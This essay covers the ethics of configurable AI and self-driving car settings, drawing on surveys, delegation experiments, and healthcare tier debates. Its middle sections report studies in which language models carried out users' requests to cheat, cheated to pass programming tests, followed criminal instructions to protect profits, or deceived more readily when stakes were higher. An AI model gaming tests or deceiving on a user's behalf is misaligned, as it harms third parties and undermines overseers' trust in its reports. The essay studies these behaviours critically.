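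In a prisoner's dilemma, people have a selfish reason to accept a mandate because the harm they do to others comes back to them. The harm done to Cara doesn't come back to whoever causes it. The people in the coding firm's database are in the same position as Cara. The firm's agent can expose their medical or financial records, and they have no agent that could do the same to the firm.

Gogoll and Müller would answer that nobody knows what position they will be in during a future accident, so everyone should assume an equal chance of each. Hübner and White compare this to an argument by the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined people choosing how to distribute resources without knowing which person they would be. A rational person would then want the highest average welfare. But Harsanyi required this ignorance for the sake of fairness, whereas Gogoll and Müller treat it as a fact about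 traffic. The assumption of equal chances doesn't hold for Cara, who knows she will never be the passenger, or for a company, which has no medical records to lose. A fair-minded owner should still count Cara's risk equally, but for moral reasons rather than out of self-interest.

Hübner and White think minimizing harm could also wrong bystanders. They cite the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, in which a computer randomly picks a healthy person to be killed whenever their organs could save two or more patients. Everyone's chance of survival goes up, but most people still find the scheme unacceptable. Hübner and White argue that a car likewise shouldn't drive into a café to save a larger number of people on the road. They would let it minimize harm only among people already involved in the crash.

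They offer two definitions of "involved" without choosing between them. It could mean everyone the car would hit if it stayed on course, or everyone who knowingly entered traffic and accepted its dangers. A cyclist in the next lane is involved only under the second definition. Either way, the rule suits emergencies better than ordinary driving. A car that passes a café always has some tiny chance of hitting the people inside. A complete ban on endangering them would keep cars off the street, so someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

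### What people say they want

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016; reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one survey of 182 people, 76% said it was more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Their median answer for how such cars should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize deaths). Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

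People were less keen to buy such a car. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy each kind of car. With a family member aboard, the median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more people, and 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the self-sacrificing one a median of 50 points when judging its morality, 50 when choosing for other people's cars, and 33 when choosing for their own.

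This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, and Anna and Ben would both vote for a rule that bound them both, since it would cut their risk from 11 to 10. Unlike Anna and Ben, the people in the surveys mostly didn't want a rule. When 376 of them rated whether the law should enforce such sacrifices, the average was below 50 in every scenario. In a final survey, 393 people said how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, and the median was 59 without government regulation of the algorithm and 21 with it. Perhaps they compared the regulated car with driving themselves, an option the game doesn't include. They may also have imagined themselves only as passengers, not as the pedestrians the rule would save.

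I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, the participants were not a representative sample, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion could change. The questions were also about certain death. In a representative German survey, Krügel used interactive pictures of ordinary traffic, where each maneuver changed the risks to different people. Participants were willing to take on some risk to protect other road users. If that holds more widely, people may accept fairer settings when these only slightly raise their own risk, as is usually the case, even if they refuse to buy a car that might deliberately kill them.

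### A mandate that puts buyers off

Even a mandate that makes each car safer could cost lives if it makes people keep driving themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million human drivers cause 100 deaths a year. A million self-driving cars cause 20 with selfish settings and 18 with impartial ones. If half of all drivers switch to self-driving cars when they can choose the setting, there are 60 deaths per million cars. With a mandate, there are

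100 − 82 × *u* deaths, where *u* is the share of drivers who switch.

The mandate leads to fewer than 60 deaths only if *u* is above 48.8%. A mandate that put off just over 1 driver in 100 would lose its benefit, and if uptake fell to 40%, there would be 67 deaths. A mandate can lose many buyers and still do better than free choice only if the selfish setting is much worse. For example, if selfish cars caused 40 deaths instead of 20, free choice would lead to 70, and the mandate would do better as long as uptake stayed above about 37%.

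The argument is weaker over longer periods. Once everyone has a self-driving car, the mandate in the original example saves two lives per million cars every year and can no longer slow adoption. This is a reason to delay a mandate, though people who have paid for a selfish setting may fight a later attempt to remove it.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports the same reluctance in a survey in the UK and Japan. Whichever setting was mandated, fewer people said they would buy the car than when no algorithm was specified. The paper suggests that letting owners choose might therefore save the most lives, at least at first. But people who hear nothing about an algorithm may not be thinking about crashes, so their answers are a poor guide to how they would react to a car that let them choose its ethical settings. Most Japanese participants wanted cars to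 give priority to pedestrians, which doesn't fit the prediction that everyone will choose selfishly.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later generalized the problem in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. People who dislike a machine's ethics can refuse to use it, and then it does no good, however well philosophers designed it. They can also opt out by declining to register as organ donors, or by electing judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms. Bonnefon and colleagues don't say whether designers should give in to the public or try to persuade it, but they think either approach requires knowing what people will accept.

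Users have a kind of veto that third parties lack, because a buyer who dislikes impartial cars can keep his old one, while pedestrians can't avoid other people's selfish cars. The veto matters most when the machine is much safer for outsiders than whatever people would use instead, which is why the argument is strong for self-driving cars. It may be weak for the coding agent. If a firm rejected an agent with no fast setting and went back to careful human programmers, the people in its database might be no worse off. But if the firm bought a reckless agent from another seller, those people would be worse off, and a rule that covered only one seller would have achieved little.

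### No ethics settings at all

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović compares letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings, mandating one setting for all cars, and having no settings. He defends the last option, under which cars would have no programmed rules for choosing one human life over another. He concedes that a mandatory setting to minimize deaths would save the most lives. He expects that having no settings would save fewer and personal settings the fewest, because he assumes most owners would choose selfish ones.

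Bracanović objects to personal settings because an owner who programs a car to sacrifice other people uses them merely as a means to his own survival. He argues that a mandate also uses people this way, on the state's behalf, and takes the moral decision away from the passenger. He also thinks a mandate would frighten people for the same reason the survival lottery would, because anyone could die if they happened to cross a street when sacrificing them would save a larger group.

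People might feel this fear, but he offers no evidence that they would and says he isn't trying to settle how people would react. People already accept the chance that a stranger's car will kill them at random, and a mandate would reduce that chance. He replies that this reasoning would also justify the survival lottery. The comparison works fairly well for a car that swerves into a café, but less well when everyone at risk is already on the road.

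A larger difficulty is that a car without ethics settings still distributes risk. Bracanović quotes an example by Bonnefon and colleagues in which two companies' cars each prevent 80% of traffic deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, and the other's split them nine to one in the passengers' favor. If there were 100 deaths before, the first company's cars would still kill ten passengers and ten pedestrians, while the second's would kill two passengers and 18 pedestrians. This difference could come from how fast the cars go and how much room they leave cyclists, without any rule about whose life matters more. Regulators can still judge a design by whom it hurts, even if it has no ethics setting. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that many regulators banned bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some cars, because they harmed pedestrians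 and people in other vehicles.

Removing the settings therefore leaves the decision with whoever designs the rest of the car. Krügel makes a similar point about the suggestion that a car should simply brake, since cars have to distribute risk in regular traffic too. The coding agent can't avoid the decision either, because it has to stop checking its work at some point, and stopping earlier puts the people whose records are in the database at more risk.

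Bracanović's proposal is more workable as a ban on particular reasons for choosing a victim. Germany has partly done this. According to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, a car facing an unavoidable risk to human life may not consider people's personal characteristics. The law doesn't define these characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car could treat a jaywalker differently from someone who obeyed the rules. It is also unclear whether a car may count how many people it would hit, though Germany's ethics commission opposed sacrificing one person to save several. Such a rule would stop an owner from buying a car that spares the young or the rich, but it wouldn't stop the second company from selling one that kills 18 pedestrians for every two passengers.

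## What do people do when they are given such a control?

When researchers give people a dial that runs from accuracy to profit, most turn it at least partly toward profit. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report die rolls and let some of them hand the reporting to a machine (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*). These experiments paid small amounts of real money for a selfish choice, whereas the surveys about self-sacrificing cars asked people to imagine a purchase.

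### Four ways to report a die roll

Each participant watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
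|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Stated which number to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports, from fully honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| Turning a dial | Picked one of seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever method they were given, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. So forcing people to use a machine didn't cause the cheating.

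The 15% figure is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, since only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest. The dial may therefore exaggerate how many people set out to cheat. But people were leaning toward profit. Random choice would put only one in six of the cheaters at the maximum, and between a third and a half of them were there, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release on the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

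Participants who cheated fully gained only 25 cents, the money came from a research budget, and nobody faced a penalty. Some participants may have seen the task as a game, although it does predict real behavior such as dodging train fares. The samples roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. A company choosing how its agent treats strangers has much more to gain, but also a reputation to lose, so it could cheat more or less than the participants did.

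### What the label does

Most people don't like to see themselves as dishonest, and Köbis and colleagues think the dial helps them avoid this when they cheat. A rule such as "if the roll is 1, report 6" makes them spell out the lie, but with the dial, they ask for profit and the machine fills in the false numbers. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Rahwan compares using the dial to asking someone to minimize your tax bill and then looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

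The dial doesn't show people what the machine will do, and its labels make the machine's behavior sound innocent. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues) tested these two features separately with 788 people and the same dial. Some participants could preview the reports that each setting would produce from ten sample rolls. They looked at an average of 7.5 settings before choosing, compared with 2.8 for people without the preview, but cheated just as much. Relabeling the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" raised the share of people at the honest end from 11% to 30% and lowered the share at the other end from 31% to 20%.

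So people seem to mind asking for something called cheating more than they mind knowing they will get it. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) similarly found that wording that turned a deceptive choice into an explicit lie made participants considerably more truthful.

A dial marked "profit" may also look like permission to cheat. Researchers had included it in a paid experiment, so a participant could reasonably think that using it was part of the task. The word "cheating" rules out that interpretation. These experiments can't separate the effect of guilt from that of misunderstanding the rules, but the difference may not matter much for products, since a setting on a reputable company's menu looks like permission too.

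If the seller of the coding agent called its quick setting "fast" and printed the 1% leak rate underneath, many firms might read the number and choose the setting anyway. Calling it "more leaks" would probably deter more of them, so sellers have a good reason to avoid that name. Product names tend to describe what the customer gets, as with the "chill" and "assertive" modes in Tesla's self-driving software.

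Köbis would like limits on vague instructions that state only a goal in sensitive areas such as finance and healthcare. Such limits would be hard to apply to AI agents, because customers buy them largely to avoid writing a rule for every step.

Sellers could instead let customers choose between agents with known records, as Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend for attitudes to risk. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people saw several agents' past die-roll reports and chose an agent to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. A public record that helps a cautious traveler find a cautious booking agent would therefore work just as well for someone who wants an agent that cheats.

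### Written instructions and a charity that loses money

Most customers now instruct AI systems in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. They said they had asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, close to the rate for explicit rules, and they didn't ask for significantly more from the chatbot than from the human agent. Outside readers found requests for cheating in 40% of the instructions, perhaps because some writers were hinting. Scientific American quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

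The agents' behavior differed more than the instructions they received. Human agents could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted, but carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. About 15 in every 100 instructions asked for full cheating, so people would have carried out roughly six of them and GPT-4 14. A firm that replaces its staff with AI agents may lose some employees who would have refused such requests.

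In the fourth study, cheating hurt a charity rather than the researchers. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with a 35% "tax" going to the Red Cross. On average, they told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61%. Both rates are lower than for the die rolls, possibly because cheating hurt the charity, but the task had also changed from inflating a number to evading a tax.

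The tax study is the closest of the four to a product that can harm third parties. However, participants wrote instructions instead of turning a dial, so the experiment doesn't show whether 85% of people would also turn a dial toward profit at the Red Cross's expense. It does show that many people struggle to instruct an agent. Köbis and colleagues had to discard the responses of 257 of the 993 participants, whose instructions made no sense, often because they told the agent to change the tax rate.

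### Telling the model not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues also tested messages meant to stop the cheating. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest prohibited it outright. They put each message either in the system prompt, which contains the operator's background instructions, or at the end of the user's message. Without any of these messages, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating at dice in this test, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

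Every version made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models kept cheating in most cases unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the user's message. An operator could add such a sentence automatically, but would have to know in advance what counts as cheating in each task.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven newer models on programming jobs where a test contradicted the written specification. The agent's instructions were to follow the specification and pass every test. Two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five cheated to pass the tests in 88% of runs. The researchers then added one sentence that ranked the two goals. None of the models cheated in 280 further runs, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

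That is a much better result than the general reminders produced with the older models. It suggests that a developer or operator could prevent a lot of cheating by stating its priorities clearly, though a customer who profits from the cheating has no reason to add the sentence.

Models also vary in what they will do for such a customer. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits, and 12 followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted were GPT-5.2, o3 and two Claude models. One of those Claude models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice, so a model that won't cover up a violent crime may still do small dishonest favors.

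The amount of money could matter for models as well as people. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* reports that GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 deceived more often when more money was at stake, and more readily to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. The researchers did not trust the results from newer models, which too often suspected they were being tested.

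### When programming a car made people more cooperative

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found nearly the opposite of what Köbis and colleagues found. In their experiments with 1,225 volunteers, people cooperated more when they programmed a self-driving car in advance than when they decided on the spot, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). Gratch said the team had expected machines to make people more selfish.

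Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, with 96 Americans in groups of four. Each person chose ten times whether to run the air conditioning in a stopped car, which would make them more comfortable but harm the environment. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car left the air conditioning off more often, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves. The effect persisted in a later experiment where people could change their minds at any time. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports the researchers' explanation that immediate rewards stand out less to people who are planning ahead.

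Other researchers have found similar effects. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* reports that people cooperate more when they program a car in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) found that people were also more generous when they acted through agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that individual gains in that study were very unequal and that most players would have preferred to play for themselves. The effect also depends on the task. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), a preprint of the same study, cites a bargaining experiment in which people designed agents that were less fair than people tend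 to be in person.

The dice and car experiments differ partly in how well people behaved without a machine. 95% of people reported their dice honestly, so delegation could raise honesty only slightly but could lower it a lot. In the air-conditioning game, many people were already choosing selfishly, so planning ahead could help.

The instructions were also different. Participants who programmed the car chose the action itself, air conditioning on or off, and couldn't use a vague goal to avoid making that choice explicitly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who wrote exact rules for the die rolls also chose every action, and their honesty still fell from 95% to 75%. The kind of act may also matter. Misreporting a die roll yourself is a lie, and delegating gives you some distance from it. Running the air conditioning isn't a lie, so there is less to gain from that distance.

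The two games also differed in who lost out. In the car game, it was the other players, who faced the same choice and could respond in the next round, like Anna and Ben on the road. In the die-roll game, it was the researchers, who paid for inflated rolls and couldn't respond during the game, so they were more like Cara, the cyclist with no setting of her own.

The dial experiments resemble the choice of a coding agent more closely than the car experiments do. A firm that picks "fast" is choosing a benefit for itself, and it harms people in Cara's position without ever asking for a leak. The car experiments are a better guide to products whose customers answer a concrete question in advance, such as whether the car should let other drivers merge. In both sets of experiments the researchers wrote the options, whereas real customers would choose from a seller's menu. Köbis and colleagues also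 didn't charge extra for the profitable end of the dial, while some real customers would have paid for the selfish setting.

### Defaults and visible settings

After trying both, 74% of participants in the third and fourth studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves than delegate them. Köbis and colleagues suggest always letting people do the task themselves, or making that the default, though they didn't test whether this would reduce cheating. This is sensible for a tax return, but a firm with 1,000 programming jobs is unlikely to go back to doing them by hand, so the agent's starting setting matters more there. Neither dial experiment compared different starting settings.

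Making the choice visible to other people might discourage selfishness, but the closest evidence is about whether people use an AI at all. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games, some with the option of letting ChatGPT decide for them. When they had this option, they used it 38% of the time if the other player would know and 41% if the other player wouldn't.

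In a prisoner's dilemma, 56% of people cooperated with a human partner, but only 49% cooperated when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the partner. Some players could personalize the AI by answering seven questions, including one about selfishness or altruism, but this changed neither how often they delegated nor how well others treated them. Their partners knew that the AI followed the player's answers, but not what those answers were, so they couldn't reward a generous player or avoid a selfish one. People do appear to respond to such differences when they can see them. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people's usual reluctance to cooperate with machines disappeared when the AI agent acted fairly, but not when it acted selfishly or altruistically.

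Owners might also copy each other's settings. USC Viterbi's *what might sheep and driverless cars have in common* (2021) describes a later study by de Melo's team, who suggest that publicizing how other owners had programmed their cars to protect people outside the car might persuade more owners to do the same. Publicity could have the opposite effect if most owners had chosen selfish settings.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what might happen if everyone could see which AI a person had chosen. People choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves its user free to cheat. Some people are selfish, and the rest are "conditional cooperators", who want to cooperate with anyone likely to do the same. Nobody can tell which type another person is.

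In a made-up example, two people earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth another 3 from mutual cooperation. If only a quarter of people are conditional cooperators, trusting a stranger is too risky, so everyone cheats and earns 1.

Now one conditional cooperator adopts the AI that can only cooperate. Others like her see it and cooperate, so a quarter of the time she gets 3 in money and 3 in satisfaction. Selfish people also see it and cheat her, so she gets nothing the rest of the time. Her average is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, which is better than 1, so she is glad to have the AI. But she averages only 0.75 in money, while each person who cheats her earns 5.

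Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore become rarer until nobody wants the cooperative AI. The result is purely theoretical, and people don't necessarily become selfish just because selfish people earn more. The assumption is more realistic for firms, since the ones that lose money tend to close.

The outcome can be much better if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing their AI. Everyone, including selfish people, can then adopt the cooperative AI and turn away anyone who hasn't, although Ao and Wu also find outcomes in which selfish people still have an advantage. If the setting is visible, a patient could check how a clinic's agent handles records before deciding whether to sign up, but she would have no such choice with a company that had bought her records from someone else.

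## Is it fair if people who pay more get a system that favours them?

If sellers charged extra for an AI system that favours its buyer, wealthy people and large firms would get most of the advantage, and people with less money would more often have to deal with systems that favour someone else. Philosophers and judges have argued about a similar arrangement in medicine, where many countries let patients pay for better or faster care than the public system offers.

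### A decent minimum

The usual defense of paid tiers in medicine is that a government owes everyone a decent minimum of care, and people may then spend their own money on more. The bioethicists Benjamin Krohmal and Ezekiel Emanuel defend tiers in *Tiers Without Tears* (2007). Paul Menzel, writing for The Hastings Center, agrees that extra tiers can be compatible with justice once everyone has basic care. He adds that the limits of basic care should arguably reflect what a person of modest means would choose, rather than a wealthy person.

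According to *Principles for Just Prioritization of Expensive Biological Therapies*, Denmark's public health system covers much more than primary and acute care. Patients still pay part of the cost of dentists and pharmacy medicines, and they can go to a private hospital at their own expense.

It is hard to say what belongs in the minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care* criticizes two common shortcuts. Lists of covered services rarely come with reasons for what they include, and an average insurance package reproduces whatever is wasteful or missing in the existing system. The encyclopedia also describes a stricter view, that the care people use should depend only on their need. On this view, if two people are equally sick and the richer one gets more treatment, that is unfair even if both are above the minimum. Gutmann's *For and against Equal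 Access to Health Care* discusses a similar principle of equal access, which permits differences that come from medical need, patients' informed wishes or the way people choose to live. But the principle doesn't determine how much care a country provides, so a country could satisfy it with bad care for everyone.

For AI, a decent minimum would mean a reasonably capable assistant for everyone. This would help people who can't afford the best agent, but it wouldn't protect strangers whom the best agent harms, for example by leaking their medical records.

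### What a private tier does to public patients

Opponents of paid tiers argue that tiers make the common system worse, because doctors who treat private patients have less time for public ones, and influential people who no longer use public hospitals have less reason to push for improvements. Hughes, in *Egalitarian Provision of Necessary Medical Treatment*, opposes tiers but doesn't rely on the second, political argument. He thinks it may be true, but he also thinks unequal access could improve care for the poor in the long run.

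Canadian courts have considered whether private care hurts public patients. In *Chaoulli v. Quebec* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled four to three that Quebec's ban on private insurance for publicly covered care violated the province's own charter of rights. The majority wasn't convinced that the ban was necessary, since other countries allow private insurance alongside good public systems. Hughes notes that Quebec responded by allowing private insurance for only a few procedures, at first hip and knee replacements and cataract operations.

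The owner of a private surgical clinic in Vancouver challenged similar laws in British Columbia. The province bars doctors in its public plan from charging patients more than the plan pays, and it effectively prevents the sale of private insurance for the same services. In 2020, the trial judge, John Steeves, accepted that these laws kept some patients from getting timely care. The University of Toronto's *Cambie Surgeries Corporation v British Columbia (Attorney General)* cites his finding that 41.3% of patients needing elective surgery in early 2018 waited longer than recommended. Torys' *BC Court of Appeal upholds legislation preventing parallel private healthcare services* (2022) reports that he also found private clinics could shorten delays for some patients. But he upheld the laws because he expected a private tier to make public patients wait longer.

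The clinic had argued that private care would relieve the public system by taking patients out of its queue. The effect depends on how many operations the private patients use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region's surgeons do 100 operations a month for 100 new patients. If 20 of those patients go private for 20 operations, the surgeons can still treat the other 80, and nobody in the public queue waits longer. But if the private clinics also attract ten people who would otherwise have managed without surgery, only 70 operations remain for the 80 public patients, and the queue grows by ten people a month. The region could avoid this if surgeons worked longer hours to earn the private fees.

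The clinic cited Britain, which has both public and private healthcare, as proof that the two are compatible. ABlawg's *Private Health Care and the Law Part 2* reports that about 10% of people there have private insurance, mainly to avoid waiting. However, York University's *No Constitutional Right to Private Healthcare, rules Cambie Surgeries v BC* (2020) points out that doctors in the British public system are government employees whose hours are regulated by that system, whereas doctors in British Columbia choose how to spend their time. A private tier probably does less damage to a public system that can stop it from taking staff.

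In *Cambie Surgeries Corporation v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (2022), the province's Court of Appeal upheld the laws, although it thought they did more harm than the trial judge had found. All three judges agreed that the laws deprived some patients of the right to life as well as security of the person. Two found this consistent with the principles of fundamental justice. The third, Justice Fenlon, called the harm grossly disproportionate but still thought the province could justify it. Law360 Canada's *B.C. Appeal Court decision not ‘slam dunk’ for public health care* quotes the majority's reasoning that without the laws, people in the public system might wait longer or not get the care they need. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal.

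The ruling is weaker evidence about healthcare policy than it may appear. The Court of Appeal deferred to the trial judge's findings and said it wasn't deciding the best way to run a health system. It also objected to describing private care as a service for the "healthy and wealthy", because many people might be able to afford insurance for it. In *BC Ruling Should Spark A Real Conversation About Private Healthcare*, the economist Åke Blomqvist thinks most Canadians agree that access should depend on need, but he is less sure they agree on suppressing private care.

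The effect on doctors' time is easier to see in concierge medicine, in which patients pay a doctor an annual fee for quick access and longer appointments. Alexander, Kurlander and Wynia (2005) surveyed American doctors and found that those who charged such a fee averaged 898 patients, while other doctors averaged 2,303. At those averages, each doctor who switches leaves about 1,400 people to find another doctor. Only 5% of the concierge doctors' patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes, compared with 15% of other doctors' patients. The survey compared different doctors instead of following the same ones over time, and some concierge doctors might have retired or cut their hours if they couldn't charge a fee.

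### Forbidding extras

Suppose a rich patient would pay for a machine that nobody would otherwise build. If the government forbids the purchase, she is worse off and nobody is better off. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection, and it is a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Hughes argues that some extras are unfair for a different reason. He imagines a cancer patient who has a 40% chance of surviving five years after a $10,000 treatment and an 80% chance after a $100,000 one. The government can't afford the expensive treatment for everyone. If it is for sale, a patient without the money can get it legally only if someone richer decides to help. The richer person can refuse on a whim, and the law still forbids the patient to steal it. Hughes thinks no legal system should give one citizen such power over another's life. He would therefore have a public body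 decide who gets the treatment and defend its reasons in public. Nobody could buy the treatment privately, even if the body decided that no one should get it.

He doesn't object to people buying yachts, because nobody's life depends on having one. He concedes that his policy could worsen care even for the poor, since high prices paid by rich patients might fund research into drugs that become cheap once their patents expire, and a poor patient would lose the chance to ask for charity. That is a lot to give up, and a patient who could have raised the $100,000 from friends may not feel freer when the policy stops them from doing so.

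The leveling-down objection is more convincing for most AI products. If OpenAI couldn't sell faster answers or a longer memory, its paying customers would be worse off and its other users would usually gain nothing. But the objection doesn't apply to the coding agent's fast setting, because banning that setting would help the people whose data the agent might leak.

Hughes's own argument fits those people quite well. If caution costs extra, their privacy depends on whether the firm decides to pay for it, and the firm doesn't have to give them a reason. But he doesn't want governments to equalize every risk. He accepts that people can reasonably drive to work even if they could travel more safely, so his argument is about serious threats to life and health. It would presumably cover an agent that might give a hospital patient the wrong drug, but not one that might reveal what cake she ordered.

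### Surgeons and computing power

Private medicine mostly hurts other people indirectly, by using up doctors' time. There are exceptions, such as the people described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who save money by going without insurance and still get treatment when they fall ill, which raises costs for everyone who paid. But a private knee operation doesn't directly harm public patients, and if the province trained enough surgeons, the indirect harm would largely disappear.

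Computing power is the closest thing in AI to a surgeon's time. When Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 until it had more capacity, it was rationing computing power by price. If business customers' agents use all the available chips, people on a free plan may have to wait or use a weaker model, much like the 80 patients who had 70 operations between them. The political argument might also apply, since journalists and officials with expensive agents may not notice that the free ones have become worse.

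The supply of computing power can grow faster than the supply of surgeons, though. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, while an AI company can spend this year's subscription money on chips for next year. Paid tiers may fund better free ones, just as cheap versions of a product can bring in customers whom a single high price would exclude. This is less likely when chip factories are already at full capacity, because AI companies would then mostly be bidding against each other for the same chips.

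More computing power doesn't fix the harm from a setting that favours the customer. If the fast coding agent runs twice as many jobs, it causes twice as many leaks. The healthcare debate is therefore a good guide to selling speed or priority, where other customers lose out. Roads are a much better comparison for selling systems that give less weight to strangers' interests, because a car can injure people directly.

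### Fair shares of risk

Wealthier people will probably be the first to own self-driving cars, while everyone else keeps driving ordinary ones. In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that manufacturers shouldn't let the wealthy use this period to push the dangers of the road onto other people. His principle, Fair Risk Distribution, is that self-driving cars should spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to.

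In one of his examples, a bus on a cliffside road swerves around an animal and into the path of a self-driving car. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff with 31 people aboard. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus is 99% likely to be safe. Staying in the lane therefore means about 28 expected deaths, while hitting the wall means less than half of one. A car that always put its occupant first would stay in its lane. With Contissa and colleagues' Ethical Knob, the car would do so only if its owner valued his own life above the lives of more than 270 strangers.

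Berkey considers reducing total harm a compelling reason to depart from equality, so his principle doesn't require leveling down. He also thinks pedestrians and cyclists may deserve more than equal protection, since they put other people at little risk.

He would give the owners of self-driving cars some priority if the cars cost no more than ordinary ones, because everyone else would then be choosing to drive something more dangerous. He objects to wealthy people buying protection that others can't afford, and he has the same worry about large SUVs, which most people think are acceptable to sell.

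The price of the fast setting matters much less for the people in the coding firm's database, who are in a similar position to Berkey's pedestrians. Making the setting free would be fairer to small firms, but more firms would then use it. Equal access to a harmful setting can therefore be worse for third parties than unequal access.

A critic could say that even selfish self-driving cars would make everyone safer than they are today, so nobody can complain. Berkey agrees that such cars would be better than no self-driving cars, but he doubts that those are the only options, because people who learn how safe impartial cars are should be willing to buy them. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give some reason to doubt that prediction.

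Berkey concludes that each company has a duty not to be the first to sell a car that systematically favors its occupants, but that once one company does, the others are probably free to copy it. He reasons that most customers would switch anyway, so holding back would protect nobody. This duty would be easy to evade in practice, since every company could point to a rival's product and say it wasn't first. Berkey doesn't expect many firms to comply, and would ideally like the law to forbid such cars.

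### What should not be for sale

In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), the philosopher Debra Satz looks for four warning signs that a market is wrong. Some of the people involved may know too little or have too little control, or they may be so desperate that they would accept any terms. The market may also do extreme harm to individuals, or damage society by making it hard for people to deal with one another as equals.

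By these standards, most paid AI versions are acceptable. A company that pays for a tougher negotiator is neither ignorant nor desperate. The fast coding agent has the first warning sign, because the people in the database don't know about the choice and can't affect it. It may also have the third if the records are sensitive enough. An agent that helped landlords find and exploit each tenant's greatest fear might have all four. Satz doesn't think every bad market should be banned, and the remedy depends on what is wrong with it. If the problem is ignorance, for example, telling people more may be enough.

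In *What Money Can't Buy*, Michael Sandel (2012) separates two objections to selling things. The first is that a sale can be unfair, as when poor people can't afford what is for sale or sell something only because they need the money. The second is that putting a price on something can corrupt it by changing how people think about it. One of his examples of things for sale in America is a doctor's cell phone number, for $1,500 a year and up. Giving poor patients the money for it would answer the first objection but not the second. Similarly, critics who called Grok's paywall insulting to victims weren't objecting that some X users couldn't afford to alter the photographs.

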